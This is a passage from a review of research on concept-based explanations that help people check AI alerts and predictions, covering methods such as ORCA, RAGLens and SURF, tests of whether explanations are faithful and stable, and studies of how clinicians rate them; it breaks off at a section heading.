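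In one of the paper's examples, a photo of a ship also shows a road, and an ordinary model confidently labels it "automobile". The best-matching descriptions include "road vehicle" and "four wheels", which belong to cars, and "cargo area" and "trailer", which belong to trucks. Suppose K is 5, with car descriptions ranked first, second and fourth and truck descriptions ranked third and fifth. The basic confidence in "automobile" is then 0.6 and the rank-aware confidence is 0.68. Both are below a threshold of 0.7, so either would trigger a warning. A person who looks for the "four wheels" should quickly notice the mistake.

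To compare the methods, Nguyen and colleagues set each threshold so that 95% of right predictions pass without a warning. They then count the wrong predictions that also pass. These are the results for one of the two versions of CLIP they tested:

| Wrong predictions that pass without a warning | Usual confidence | Basic ORCA | Rank-aware ORCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 everyday classes) | 58.7% | 50.5% | 52.7% |
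| CIFAR-100 (100 everyday classes) | 71.1% | 67.4% | 67.0% |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | 72.9% | 69.2% | 71.7% |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 80.2% | 77.8% | 71.3% |
| RESISC45 (aerial images) | 80.4% | 86.3% | 76.5% |

ORCA usually catches more errors than the standard score, but it still misses most errors. On ImageNet, basic ORCA gets 63% of its predictions right. Out of 1,000 photos, it would flag about 114 of the 370 wrong predictions and 32 of the 630 right ones. Most of its warnings would be justified, but 30% of the predictions without a warning would be wrong. A reviewer who trusted every prediction without a warning would accept 256 errors.

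The gains are smaller on AUC, which doesn't depend on a single threshold. Rank-aware ORCA beat the usual score by 0.1 to 2.3 percentage points with this version of CLIP. With the other version, an existing method did better than ORCA on CIFAR-10. The stronger argument for ORCA is that its warnings come with reasons a person can check. However, Nguyen and colleagues interpret the example failures themselves and report no test with other people.

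### Checking whether the concepts fit the answer

Another way to catch mistakes is to predict the class and the concepts separately and check that they agree. *Providing Error Detection for Deep Learning Image Classifiers Using Self-Explainability* (Karimi, Heidarshenas and Edmonson, 2022) does this for 43 types of German traffic sign. For example, the sign "prohibited for all vehicles" has the concepts "circle" and "red". If the network predicts this sign but misses the circle, or detects an extra concept such as "triangle", the system signals an error.

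Disagreement between the predicted class and the predicted concepts would be a poor warning sign in a concept bottleneck model, where the two would usually agree even when both were wrong. Predicting them separately allows them to disagree, but users can then no longer correct the class by editing a concept.

A concept only helps to catch a confusion between a sign that has it and a sign that doesn't. "Two cars" can reveal that the network has mistaken "no passing" for "end of speed limit 80". It can't reveal a mix-up between "no passing" and "end of no passing zone", because both signs show two cars. If k of the N signs have a concept, the share of possible confusions it can catch is

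2k(N − k) / (N(N − 1))

For 43 signs, this is never more than about 51%, so the system needs several concepts. Karimi and colleagues chose five: "circle", "triangle", "black", "number 0" and "red". But five yes-or-no concepts allow only 32 combinations, so some of the 43 signs must share a combination, and the check can't reliably tell those signs apart.

The tests of the check used images altered to fool the network. At the strongest setting, the network misread 88 of every 100 signs, and the check caught 72 of these errors. Comparing the answers of two ordinary networks caught 77, and combining the concept check with a second network caught 86. This measure ignores false warnings, so a program that flagged every image would score 100%. The tests involved no human reviewers.

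Somebody had to list the traffic-sign concepts by hand. Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2020), in *Unifying Model Explainability and Robustness via Machine-Checkable Concepts*, avoid this by defining one concept for each pair of classes: whatever those two share and the others lack. With three classes, the expected concepts are:

| Predicted class | Cat/dog | Cat/zebra | Dog/zebra |
|---|---|---|---|
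| Cat | present | present | absent |
| Dog | present | absent | present |
| Zebra | absent | present | present |

An extra layer on the trained classifier learns to detect these concepts. If the classifier predicts "dog" but the layer detects cat/dog and cat/zebra, the concepts fit a cat, and the check flags the prediction. In general, it flags a prediction if the share of concepts that match the predicted class is below a threshold t. For CIFAR-10, which has ten classes and therefore 45 pairs, the researchers set t to 1, so a single mismatch was enough to flag a prediction.

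They then asked 150 online crowd workers to label 344 of the photos, showing each photo for one second. The following accuracies are weighted to represent the whole test set:

| | Concepts fit the prediction | Concepts don't fit |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 92.8% | 42.0% |
| Crowd workers | 91.3% | 83.2% |

(The classifier's actual accuracies on the full test set were 93% and 48%.) The flagged photos were harder for people too, but people were about twice as accurate as the classifier on them, while the classifier was slightly better on the rest. This is a good pattern for a warning, because it directs people to the photos where they can help most. However, the workers didn't see the classifier's label, the warning or the concepts, and they might do worse when checking a prediction if they were shown a wrong label.

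The check flagged about 9% of the test photos. It caught only about 40% of the classifier's errors, and nearly half of the flagged predictions were right. A calibrated confidence score gave a very similar trade-off between the number of predictions accepted and their accuracy.

The check has a clearer advantage against deliberate attacks. An attacker had to change a photo about 15 times as much to fool both the classifier and the check as to get past the calibrated confidence score. In a separate survey, people recognised altered photos 85% of the time when the attack targeted both the classifier and the check, but did no better than guessing when it targeted the classifier alone.

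Because the concepts are found automatically, they have no names. "What dogs and trucks share" may be nothing that a person could recognise, so a reviewer learns that something doesn't fit but not what. Nanda and colleagues suggest using the number of detected concepts to find problem images. Among the flagged photos that people disagreed about most, about three quarters had fewer than six detected concepts, while a normal photo has nine. However, a low count doesn't explain the many errors where the layer detects plenty of concepts.

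### Which concept would correct the mistake

When someone already knows a prediction is wrong, a conceptual counterfactual can show what would have made it right. *Meaningfully Debugging Model Mistakes using Conceptual Counterfactual Explanations* (Abid, Yuksekgonul and Zou, 2022) gives the example of a zebra that a classifier mistook for an African hunting dog. Adding "stripes" to the activations, or removing "polka dots", would push the classifier towards "zebra".

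The method starts with a bank of concept activation vectors, which for everyday photos came from 170 concepts such as "snow", "metal" and "blurriness". It then searches for the smallest realistic set of changes that corrects the answer:

minimise over w: L(y, h(a(x) + wC)) + α|w|₁ + β|w|₂

a(x) is the list of activations for the image, C is the concept bank, and w sets how much of each concept to add or remove. The function h is the rest of the network, and L is its error when the right answer is y. The α and β terms penalise large changes and favour using few concepts. Limits on w keep the method from adding a concept that the image already shows, or adding more of a concept than any of the examples contained.

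To test this, the researchers trained 20 classifiers with a planted flaw. For one, every training photo of a dog had snow in it, so the classifier misclassified photos of dogs without snow. The planted concept was among the method's top three explanations for 95% of mistakes, compared with 73% for an earlier method, CoCoX, and 2% for random choices.

Abid and colleagues also tested the method on medical images. A classifier for 114 skin conditions was trained on 259 images of allergic contact dermatitis on the lightest skin tones and only 24 on dark skin. It misdiagnosed 24 test images of the condition on dark skin, and in 23 of them "dark skin type" was among the three concepts that counted most against the correct diagnosis. A chest x-ray classifier trained only on frontal views misclassified side views, and the method identified "lateral view" as the main reason in all 150 mistakes tested.

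A developer can use these findings to choose which images to add to the training data. They are less useful to a person facing a warning, because the method needs the right answer y, which that person is still trying to work out. A dermatologist could enter the diagnosis she suspects instead, but the method would look for concepts in favour of that diagnosis whether or not it was right, so it could reinforce her guess.

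One dermatologist judged the explanations for several skin images plausible, but everyone already knew the model had got those images wrong. Abid and colleagues leave user studies to future work.

### Warnings about language-model answers

Language models often answer questions from documents a search has retrieved, and sometimes add details the documents don't support. *Toward Faithful Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Sparse Autoencoders* (Xiong, He and colleagues, 2025) presents RAGLens, which flags such answers and gives reasons. It relies on a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the language model's activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Many of these features each respond to one recognisable kind of content.

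RAGLens records the highest value of each feature anywhere in the answer. Using answers that people have labelled as supported or unsupported, it selects the most informative features and learns a curve for each:

log-odds(unsupported) = β₀ + f₁(z₁) + f₂(z₂) + …

Here z₁, z₂ and so on are the feature values, and each curve f turns a value into evidence for or against the answer. Because the formula is a sum, a reader can see how much each feature contributed. One feature responds to numbers and times that the source doesn't support, such as "at the age of 34" when the source gives no age. Another responds to well-supported words and lowers the estimated risk. RAGLens can also highlight the words that activated a feature. "Unsupported age" is an unusually good reason for a warning because the reader can check it by searching the source for an age.

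With two versions of Llama 2, an older open model, RAGLens had an AUC of 0.84 to 0.90 on two datasets. It was less reliable when trained on one dataset and tested on another, with an AUC of 0.53 to 0.80 for the smaller Llama 2 model. The feature names are also uncertain, because GPT-5 wrote them after seeing 24 examples of each feature.

Xiong and colleagues tested the explanations by having the language model use them to revise its answers. Two people then judged a sample of 45 and found unsupported content in 71% of the original answers, 62% of those revised after a warning alone, and 56% of those revised with the suspicious words highlighted. The two kinds of feedback differed by only three answers. Because the explanations went to the model, the experiment doesn't show whether they help a human reader.

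*HalluSAE* (2026) describes a similar detector that uses 100 features, some of which correspond to types of error such as "numerical shift" and "entity confusion". An expert could use these labels to decide what to check, because a shifted number and a confused entity need different checks.

The research that does involve readers uses other kinds of explanation. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) presents a method that explains in sentences why a fact-checking model is uncertain. It cites a 2026 study by Warren and colleagues, in which people rated explanations of uncertainty as more helpful than a verdict with a number, but an explanation can seem helpful without helping people catch errors. For *U-Lens* (2026), researchers asked people to highlight the parts of long chatbot answers that seemed uncertain and say what else they would want to know.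 No experiment found so far has had readers use concept-level reasons to decide whether a warning about a language model's answer was right.

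## Computational tests of whether concept explanations are true to the model

Researchers can test a concept explanation without showing it to anyone. When a fraud alert lists "suspicious delivery: 0.85", the fraud score should depend on that number, and the number should depend on the delivery address. An explanation can look sensible even if either dependency is missing. The explanation should also stay roughly the same when developers retrain the network or replace the example images that define a concept, since neither changes the case.

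### Rebuilding the output from the concepts

A surrogate is a formula or small program that predicts the model's output from the explanation alone. If its predictions are poor, the explanation may have left out something the model used, but the result also depends on the surrogate.

A good explanation can fail the test if the surrogate is too simple. Suppose a fraud score is 1 when both the phone and the delivery address are new, and 0 otherwise. Those two concepts explain the score completely. But if the four combinations are equally common, the best-fitting weighted sum gives 0.75 when both are new, 0.25 when one is, and −0.25 when neither is.

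A surrogate that is too flexible can make a bad explanation look true to the model, because it can learn the model's task itself. Kumar and Ahuja (2026), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, showed this with a photo classifier. They made a perfect explanation by using the weights of the classifier's last layer as the concepts and their importance scores. Then they replaced the importance scores with random numbers, and then the concepts as well. The table gives the share of photos for which each surrogate chose the same class as the classifier.

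| Explanation | Trained network | Fixed reconstruction | Weighted sum (SURF) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 9.0% | 100% | 100% |
| Random importance scores | 9.0% | 100% | 97.5% |
| Random concepts and scores | 97.6% | 3.3% | 1.3% |

The trained network has about a million adjustable parameters and learns to reconstruct the classifier's activations from concept values. It did far better with random concepts than with perfect ones, probably because random directions preserve a lot of information that a large network can learn to decode. The fixed reconstruction ignores the importance scores, so randomising them made no difference.

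SURF, which Kumar and Ahuja propose instead, has nothing to train. It adds up the concepts for each class i:

ŷ_i = Σ_k α_ik p_ik

Here p_ik is how strongly concept k appears in the image, α_ik is its importance for the class, and ŷ_i is the rebuilt score. They argue that a surrogate stands for the arithmetic a reader would have to do in their head to get from the explanation to the output, so an explanation that needs a surrogate with a million parameters doesn't explain much.

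Matching the top class is a weak test, as the 97.5% for random importance scores shows. SURF therefore also compares the probabilities of all the classes:

error = ½ Σ_i |p_i − p̂_i|

If the model gives two classes probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and the surrogate gives them 0.6 and 0.4, the error is 0.3. The maximum error is 1. The perfect explanation had an error of 0, and the one with random importance scores had an error of 0.862, almost as bad as the fully random one at 0.883.

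Kumar and Ahuja then tested seven methods that find concepts automatically, with five concepts per class. A sparse autoencoder had the lowest error, 0.195, and the others ranged from 0.384 to 0.932. One of them, ICE, matched the classifier's top class 98.9% of the time but had an error of 0.628. Only two methods improved steadily with more concepts.

SURF applies only to a network's last layer, where the classifier itself computes a weighted sum, so the surrogate is strong enough there. In earlier layers, the surrogate could lead the test to reject good explanations, as in the example of the new phone and the new address.

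### Hiding the evidence for a concept

A surrogate like SURF tests the link from concepts to output. Researchers can test the link from input to concepts by hiding part of an image and seeing which concept scores change. In *ConceptSMILE*, Mollapour, Dehghani and colleagues (2026) did this with 40 retinal photographs and three concepts: lesions, blood vessels and the optic disc. They divided each photo into about seven regions and blacked out 50 different combinations of them. The concept scores came either from MedSAM, which outlines structures in medical images, or from a general model that answers questions about pictures.

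They ran five tests:

| Test | What it measures | Some results |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution accuracy | Whether the regions that most affect a concept's score contain that structure | MedSAM, lesions: AUC of 0.18 to 0.37 |
| Fidelity | How well a surrogate predicts score changes from the blacked-out regions | R² of 0.85 for MedSAM and 0.51 for the general model |
| Faithfulness | Correlation between how much of the relevant evidence is hidden and how much the score changes | General model: 0.57 to 0.70 for vessels, 0.18 to 0.43 for lesions |
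| Stability | Overlap between explanations before and after adding a date or a hospital logo | MedSAM, vessels, with logo: 0.25 to 0.43 |
| Consistency | Variation when the same photo goes through again | Standard deviation below 0.02 |

(Ranges are across four sets of ten photos. R² is the share of the variation that the surrogate predicts.)

A logo has nothing to do with blood vessels, so the low overlap is a clear failure. The lesion results for MedSAM are harder to interpret. An AUC below 0.5 means the regions that most affected the lesion score tended not to contain lesions. Yet in the faithfulness test, MedSAM's lesion scores had correlations of 0.45 to 0.66, which suggests that they do respond to lesions. With ten photos per set, the audit may be too noisy to settle this. Some attribution figures for the general model also repeat numbers from the fidelity results for other photo sets,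 which looks like a copying error.

The fidelity figures also depend on the surrogate. Replacing a linear surrogate with XGBoost, a flexible program built from decision trees, raised R² for MedSAM from 0.65 to 0.85 with the same concept scores. No model in the study made a diagnosis, so the tests can't show whether a diagnosis would depend on these concepts. Mollapour and colleagues did not have clinicians assess the results.

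Some bird-recognition models score concepts without relying on the body part that the concept describes. In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) covered that body part, and the scores of one popular bottleneck variant barely changed. They also built a version that computed each score from only a small patch of the photo. Its scores for body, wing and tail concepts often relied on the bird's head.

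The labels explain much of this. In the standard version of the bird dataset, which Koh and colleagues created, every photo of a species has the same concept labels, even when a branch hides the legs. These labels match what annotators recorded for individual photos only about 82% of the time. A model can therefore reach the 3% concept error that Koh and colleagues reported only by recognising the species and filling in its typical features.

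### Information leakage

Leakage occurs when a concept's score carries information that its name doesn't convey. A fraud model could learn these scores for "suspicious delivery":

| Delivery | Payment | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Suspicious | Fraudulent | 0.9 |
| Suspicious | Honest | 0.7 |
| Ordinary | Fraudulent | 0.3 |
| Ordinary | Honest | 0.1 |

With a cut-off of 0.5, the predicted concept is correct in every case. But the rest of the network can also detect every fraud by flagging scores of 0.9 and 0.3. If the four cases are equally common, knowing whether the delivery is suspicious gives no information about fraud (0 bits), while knowing the score identifies every fraud (1 bit).

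An analyst would see only that the model had judged the delivery correctly. Suppose she checks an honest payment with a score of 0.7, agrees that the delivery is suspicious and sets the concept to 1. The network would probably treat 1 like 0.9 and change its correct answer to fraud, even though she was right about the delivery.

*Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) showed this effect on artificial data in which the concepts were unrelated to the answer. A model was still highly accurate when it passed on its concept scores as decimals, but its accuracy fell to about 0.5, no better than guessing, when it had to round them to yes or no.

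Rounding doesn't always solve the problem. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts can capture a surprising amount of information about simple images. In the bird labels, all photos of a species share one list of yes-or-no answers, so the list alone can identify the species.

Saralajew and colleagues trained classifiers on the annotators' concept labels alone, without the photos, to estimate how much of the bird models' accuracy the concepts could explain. The best classifier identified 37.5% of the birds, while published bottleneck models often exceed 70%. The annotations are noisy, so 37.5% isn't a strict upper limit, and some of the gap may come from real visual detail that yes-or-no labels miss. But when the researchers limited a network to small image patches, the accuracy they could recover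 from its concept scores fell from 72% to 43%. Most of the extra information therefore seems to come from outside the part of the bird that the concept names.

Leakage is most likely when a model's concepts leave out something important. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that recommends cancer treatment using concepts from a biopsy, such as tumour grade. Treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which none of those concepts describe. The score for tumour grade may come to carry information about spread, and a doctor who corrects the grade would then unknowingly change that information too.

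Parisini and colleagues measure leakage by comparing how much information the predicted and true concepts carry about the answer, and about each other. Their measures predicted well how models respond to corrections. But a low leakage score doesn't show that a model uses its concepts to predict the answer. *Measuring What Matters* reports a score for leakage about the answer of 0.052 for an ordinary bottleneck model and only 0.002 for a variant called ECBM. The paper explains that ECBM predicts the answer from the image rather than from its concepts, so encoding extra information in the concepts would do little to improve its predictions.

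*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) defends some leakage, because forcing a model to use an incomplete set of concepts can make it much less accurate. That is a fair argument for building models with some leakage, but someone checking an alert still can't verify information that the explanation doesn't show.

### Explanations that change with the example images

Many methods need a set of images in which people have labelled the concepts. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2023) explained the same scene classifier with two such sets, ADE20K and Pascal. The main concepts for "hockey arena" were grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard with ADE20K, but plaything and road with Pascal.

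Concept activation vectors changed too. Ramaswamy and colleagues compared the two sets' vectors for 32 concepts that could be learned reasonably well from either set. The average cosine similarity between a concept's two vectors was below 0.1, where 1 means they point the same way and a value near 0 means they are unrelated.

*On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* found that using different random comparison images can change the result, even when the labelled images stay the same. Using more random images makes the vectors more stable, but the scores calculated from them can remain unstable. *Explaining Explainability* (2024) adds that a concept's vector can mix in other concepts or depend on where in the image the concept appears.

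Ramaswamy and colleagues also found that many concepts are harder for a network to learn than the classes they explain. The median concept scored 7.6% out of a perfect 100%, while the median scene scored 37.5%. For birds, the median concept scored 2.3% and the median class 65.9%. One method explained "bathroom" using toilet, shower, countertop, bathtub and screen door, all of which were harder to learn than "bathroom". A network is unlikely to recognise a bathroom by first finding a toilet if it is worse at finding toilets than bathrooms. The concepts may just be things that tend to occur in bathrooms.

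### How many concepts people can use

The same study included an experiment with 125 online workers, most of whom knew little about machine learning. They marked which concepts they could see in a photo and then guessed which of four scenes the model had predicted. Another group saw example photos instead of concepts.

| Explanation | Concepts found | Median time per photo | Correct guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
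| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 17.4 s | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 27.5 s | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 46.2 s | 63.6% |
| Example photos | – | 11.6 s | 60.0% |

When asked to weigh simplicity against correctness, 82% of participants preferred explanations with 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and 6% chose 64. Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that explanations should use no more than 32 concepts.

This limit is rough because it comes mainly from what people said they preferred, and no one tested the recognition task with more than 32 concepts. Going from 8 to 32 made people slower and worse at spotting concepts but barely affected their guesses. Fraud analysts might cope with more because they know their concepts well, or they might only have time for fewer. JOEL's twelve concepts are within the limit, while the bird model's 112 are far above it.

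The experiment also used only photos for which the explanation, with the true concepts filled in, pointed to the model's prediction. Participants guessed what the model had predicted, not whether it was right, so the results don't measure how well they could catch its errors.

### Retraining the same network

Companies retrain their models regularly, and training starts from random numbers. In *Can We Trust Concept-Based ECG Explanations?*, Jennah, Indjaren and colleagues (2026) tested whether explanations stay consistent when a model is retrained this way. Their network detects atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, in ten-second segments of heart recordings. The original network had an AUC of 0.976 on new patients.

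One study used concept activation vectors for three concepts at three depths in the network. Irregular timing is part of what defines atrial fibrillation, so a vector for it might only separate recordings with the condition from those without it. To prevent this, the study rebuilt the vectors using only recordings without atrial fibrillation. Three of the nine results changed, including one that reversed direction.

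Next they trained four more copies of the network from different random starts, using the same patients and settings. The table shows how many of the five networks treated each concept as evidence for or against atrial fibrillation. "Unclear" means the result was not statistically significant.

| Concept | Early layer | Middle layer | Final layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular timing | 5 for | 2 for, 2 against, 1 unclear | 3 for, 2 unclear |
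| Abnormal beats | 5 for | 3 for, 2 against | 4 for, 1 unclear |
| Distance to a rhythm change | 2 for, 3 against | 4 against, 1 unclear | 2 for, 2 against, 1 unclear |

Jennah and colleagues count three of the nine combinations as replicated, two as inconclusive and four as unstable in direction. However, their rule for replication requires a significant result in all five networks, and one of the three, distance to a rhythm change in the middle layer, was significant in only four. Applied strictly, the rule leaves two replicated combinations.

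Two networks can reach the same answers in different ways, so the reversals don't prove that any one explanation was false. But an explanation that holds for one training run is weak evidence of how the next version of the model will work. A cardiologist who had learned that "irregular timing" counts toward an alert could find that it counts against the alert after an update. The test used five networks of one design, trained and tested on a single database of 84 recordings, which is enough to show that such reversals happen but not how often.

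### Estimating the noise

One reply to these problems is to estimate how uncertain each concept is and take that into account. Piratla, Heo and colleagues (2023), in *Estimation of Concept Explanations Should be Uncertainty-Aware*, do this with a method called U-ACE. It gives each concept in an image a range instead of a single value:

cos θ cos α ± sin θ sin α

The angle θ measures how well the image matches the concept's name, according to CLIP. The angle α measures how poorly the model's own activations reproduce CLIP's scores for that concept. If θ is 60° and α is 10°, the range is 0.49 ± 0.15. If α is 80° instead, the model hardly represents the concept, and the range is 0.09 ± 0.85.

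U-ACE then fits a weighted sum of the concepts to the model's output and penalises weight on uncertain ones. In a simplified case, the importance of a concept is

importance = (u · w) / (u · u + λσ²)

where w is the direction the model uses, u is the concept's average direction, σ² is the noise in that direction and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If u · w and u · u are both 1, a concept without noise has an importance of 1. With λσ² = 4, its importance falls to 0.2.

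Piratla and colleagues repeated the comparison between ADE20K and Pascal. They ranked the concepts for each scene on a scale from 0 to 1 and measured how far the ranks moved between the two image sets. The average shift was 0.41 for the standard method based on concept activation vectors and 0.19 for U-ACE. In another test, with about 2,000 possible concepts, U-ACE ranked a known misleading clue, such as a door in photos of doormats, in the top 50 for 36 of 40 classes.

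So part of the instability comes from poor estimation and can be reduced with better statistics. U-ACE can also report a margin of error, which would help a reviewer see which reasons to treat with caution. But the margin describes uncertainty about one trained model, so it wouldn't reveal that the next version might use the concept in the opposite direction. U-ACE also depends on CLIP recognising the concept, which is doubtful in specialised fields. Piratla and colleagues explain whole classes rather than single cases, and they ran no user study.

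### Why a faithful explanation may not help

A failed test is a good reason not to show a concept to a reviewer. If covering a bird's wing leaves the score for "striped wing" unchanged, the score doesn't depend on the wing. If a weighted sum of the concepts can't reproduce the model's output, a reviewer who adds them up will misunderstand how the model reached that output.

Passing these tests is much weaker evidence. If the fraud model in the trainers example had mistaken the old delivery address for a new one, "suspicious delivery" would still be a faithful explanation. An analyst who looked up the address would find the mistake, but one who didn't would have an extra reason to block the payment. The explanation and its test scores would be the same in both cases, because tests on the model can't measure whether the analyst checks the address.

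A faithful explanation can also be unreadable. The perfect explanation in Kumar and Ahuja's experiment was a copy of the classifier's weights, which a reviewer couldn't interpret. Nicolson (2024), in *Towards useful interpretability for medical imaging*, argues that researchers should measure how useful an explanation is for a specific task and type of user, because measuring how well it explains a model may be impossible. For alert checking, researchers would count the wrong alerts that reviewers reject and the right ones they confirm, with and without the concepts, and include cases where the concepts are wrong.

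## What experts say in ratings and interviews

Few researchers count the errors that experts catch with the help of an explanation. More ask experts what they think of the explanation, but many do neither. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical ultrasound*, a 2026 literature survey, covers 387 studies, and only 17 of them reported any evaluation beyond displaying the explanation.

Expert opinions can show that an explanation is confusing or uses the wrong terms, which computational tests would miss. But a high usefulness rating is ambiguous, because the explanation may have helped the expert spot a mistake or made a mistake easier to accept.

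### Concept explanations of ultrasound images

Doctors estimate a fetus's weight by measuring its head, abdomen and thigh bone on ultrasound images. The measurements are reliable only if each image shows the right cross-section, called a standard plane. Bashir, Lin and colleagues (2025) built a model that checks whether an image shows a standard plane in *Clinical validation of explainable AI for fetal growth scans*, the largest study of clinicians rating concept explanations. The model's "non-standard" label works as an alert, because the operator can retake the image or decide that it is good enough.

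The design comes from *Explainable fetal ultrasound quality assessment with progressive concept bottleneck models* (2022) and has two layers of concepts:

1. One network outlines the anatomical structures in the image.
2. Three more networks use the outlines to score the quality of each structure, the symmetry of the image and whether an operator could place the measuring marks correctly. The program calculates magnification and angle directly from the outlines.
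3. A final network uses only these scores to choose a label: standard or non-standard for each of the three planes, or "other".

The scores follow international guidelines for ultrasound, so they describe things that operators already look for.

The model labelled 96.3% of test images correctly, but the test set included images of other body parts, such as the spine, and it labelled all of those correctly. Its alerts were rarely false. Depending on the plane, 95% to 99% of the images it labelled non-standard were non-standard. Its approvals were much less reliable, as only 57% of the head images and 73% of the abdomen images it labelled standard met the standard. Someone checking this model would therefore mostly need to catch bad images that it had approved.

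Two experts reviewed the explanations for 120 images. They agreed with the outlines in 83.3% of cases and with the concept scores in 74.2%. Separately, 46 clinicians from six hospitals looked at 12 images each, some good and some poor, and said whether the outlines and the scores were useful.

| Clinicians | Found outlines useful | Found concept scores useful |
|---|---|---|
| Fetal medicine specialists and sonographers (14) | 68.9% | 80.1% |
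| Obstetricians (18) | 77.8% | 77.7% |
| Trainees (14) | 69.0% | 66.7% |
| All (46) | 72.4% | 75.0% |

The totals are 399 of 551 votes for the outlines and 412 of 549 for the scores. (The paper's discussion gives 74.5% and 74.3%, which don't match these counts.)

Clinicians found the concept scores useful about three quarters of the time, and the scores were correct about as often. Bashir and colleagues report no comparison of the two, so clinicians may have recognised the wrong scores and rated them lower, or they may have found them just as useful as the correct ones. They tended to rate the feedback lower on poor images, which is discouraging because operators most need to know what is wrong with an image when it is poor.

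The clinicians volunteered for the study, which may have made the ratings more favourable. They also couldn't correct a concept and see the label change. Bashir and colleagues did not test whether the feedback led to better scans. *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (2025), a smaller study of fetal ultrasound, gives some reason for doubt. Ten clinicians estimated fetal age from images, and their average error fell from 23.5 to 15.7 days when they saw a model's predictions. Adding explanations reduced it to 14.3 days, but this further drop was not statistically significant.

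### Five gastroenterologists, five preferences

Storås, Dreyer and colleagues (2025) compared concept explanations with ordinary heatmaps in *Exploring the clinical value of concept-based AI explanations in gastrointestinal disease detection*. Their network classifies images of the digestive tract as normal or abnormal. They sent a questionnaire to five experienced gastroenterologists familiar with machine learning.

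The questionnaire included four kinds of concept display. Concept heatmaps show where the network found "polyp" and where it found "instrument". Scores from concept activation vectors show how much each concept matters for a whole class of images. Prototype maps group images that the network handles similarly, and a matrix lists the concepts that matter most for each group.

| Explanation | Positive | Mixed | Negative |
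|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary heatmaps | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Concept heatmaps | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Concept activation vector scores | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Prototype maps | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Prototype matrices | 4 | 0 | 1 |

(For each of the last two, one of the four doctors was positive only about its use in developing models.)

The five doctors each gave a different answer when asked which explanation they would choose. One wanted ordinary heatmaps and another wanted the matrices. A third would use ordinary heatmaps to find abnormalities and concept heatmaps to characterise them. The fourth wanted a combination, and the fifth wanted no explanations during a procedure. Most agreed that doctors need as little extra information as possible during an examination. Storås and colleagues conclude that the explanations are not ready for clinical use but can help model developers.

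Concept heatmaps helped the researchers find a flaw in the network. The heatmaps suggested that it treated a visible instrument as evidence that an image was normal. To test this, the researchers pasted instruments into images that had none. Accuracy on abnormal images fell from 94.3% to 78.3%, so the network could miss disease because an instrument was in view. The scores from concept activation vectors had shown no significant effect of instruments.

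The concept heatmaps revealed the flaw but got the fewest positive ratings, one fewer than the activation vector scores, which did not reveal it. A difference of one means very little with five doctors, but the ratings did not indicate which display would expose a dangerous mistake.

One doctor raised a related problem with heatmaps. A model may correctly use a part of the image that a doctor would ignore, and the doctor may then distrust a correct answer. A low rating can therefore mean that the explanation is bad or just unfamiliar.

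### Reasons for alerts in hospital

In the two 2026 studies of hospital alerts, researchers asked clinicians what they want from the reasons attached to an alert, but neither study used concept explanations.

Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive care about a tool that raises an alert up to eight hours before a patient is likely to deteriorate. The interviewers showed them two patients' cases on a prototype screen. For each patient, two feature attribution methods listed the three factors that contributed most to the alert. For the first patient, one method ranked first the vital sign that had triggered the hospital's alarm, and the other left it out. For the second, both methods listed the right vital sign but ranked it differently.

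The disagreements didn't bother the participants much. Six of them said they trust accurate predictions more than accurate explanations. One nurse would take an alert seriously even if the explanation was poor, since the staff would have to work out what was happening to the patient anyway. Twelve of the 14 said an explanation should lead them to review the patient, and that they should weigh it against everything else they know.

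Both alerts in the interviews were correct, so the interviews don't establish that this is a sensible way to handle alerts. Rahman and colleagues chose correct alerts deliberately, partly to make sure that imperfect explanations wouldn't lead people to dismiss correct predictions. The participants never had to decide whether an odd reason meant that an alert was false. Sometimes it would, and a clinician who had learned to ignore odd reasons would miss that evidence.

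Twelve participants also said that they trust a tool more when it agrees with their own thinking. That is a risky basis for trust, because an alert is most useful when the clinician has overlooked something. But four said that a plausible explanation could challenge their view as well as reinforce it.

Some of the requests were for explanations closer to concepts. One nurse wanted the tool to show up front that a pattern suggested sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, instead of just flagging a temperature or a heart rate. Ten participants wanted information they could act on, such as trends in a patient's vital signs. They had less use for routine facts such as the length of stay, whose link to complications is already well known.

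In *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, Brown, Oguss and colleagues (2026) compared three types of explanation for a similar model. The participants were 39 nurses and physicians from two American health systems. An attribution listed the measurements that had raised the patient's risk the most. A counterfactual showed how the measurements would have to change for the patient to leave the high-risk group. A rule gave conditions that were enough to keep the patient in that group, such as a heart rate above 92 combined with a breathing rate above 20.

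After each explanation, the participants rated their agreement with several statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree).

| Statement | Attribution | Counterfactual | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| It increased my trust in the model's predictions | 0.54 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| It increased my understanding of the model | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| I understood the explanation | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.66 |

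Participants also ranked the five most important signs of risk before and after each explanation. On average, they changed the rank of 0.81 signs after seeing attributions, 0.68 after rules and 0.54 after counterfactuals.

Brown and colleagues recommend that hospitals use attributions as the main type of explanation, but for checking alerts, this goes further than the evidence. All five patients in the study were at high risk, so it was always appropriate to trust the model more. A good explanation of a false alert should reduce trust, but the study had no false alerts, so agreement that an explanation "increased my trust" is close to a measure of persuasiveness. The attributions also had an advantage because they included every measurement that appeared in the counterfactual or the rule for the same patient.

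### Warnings about a chest X-ray model

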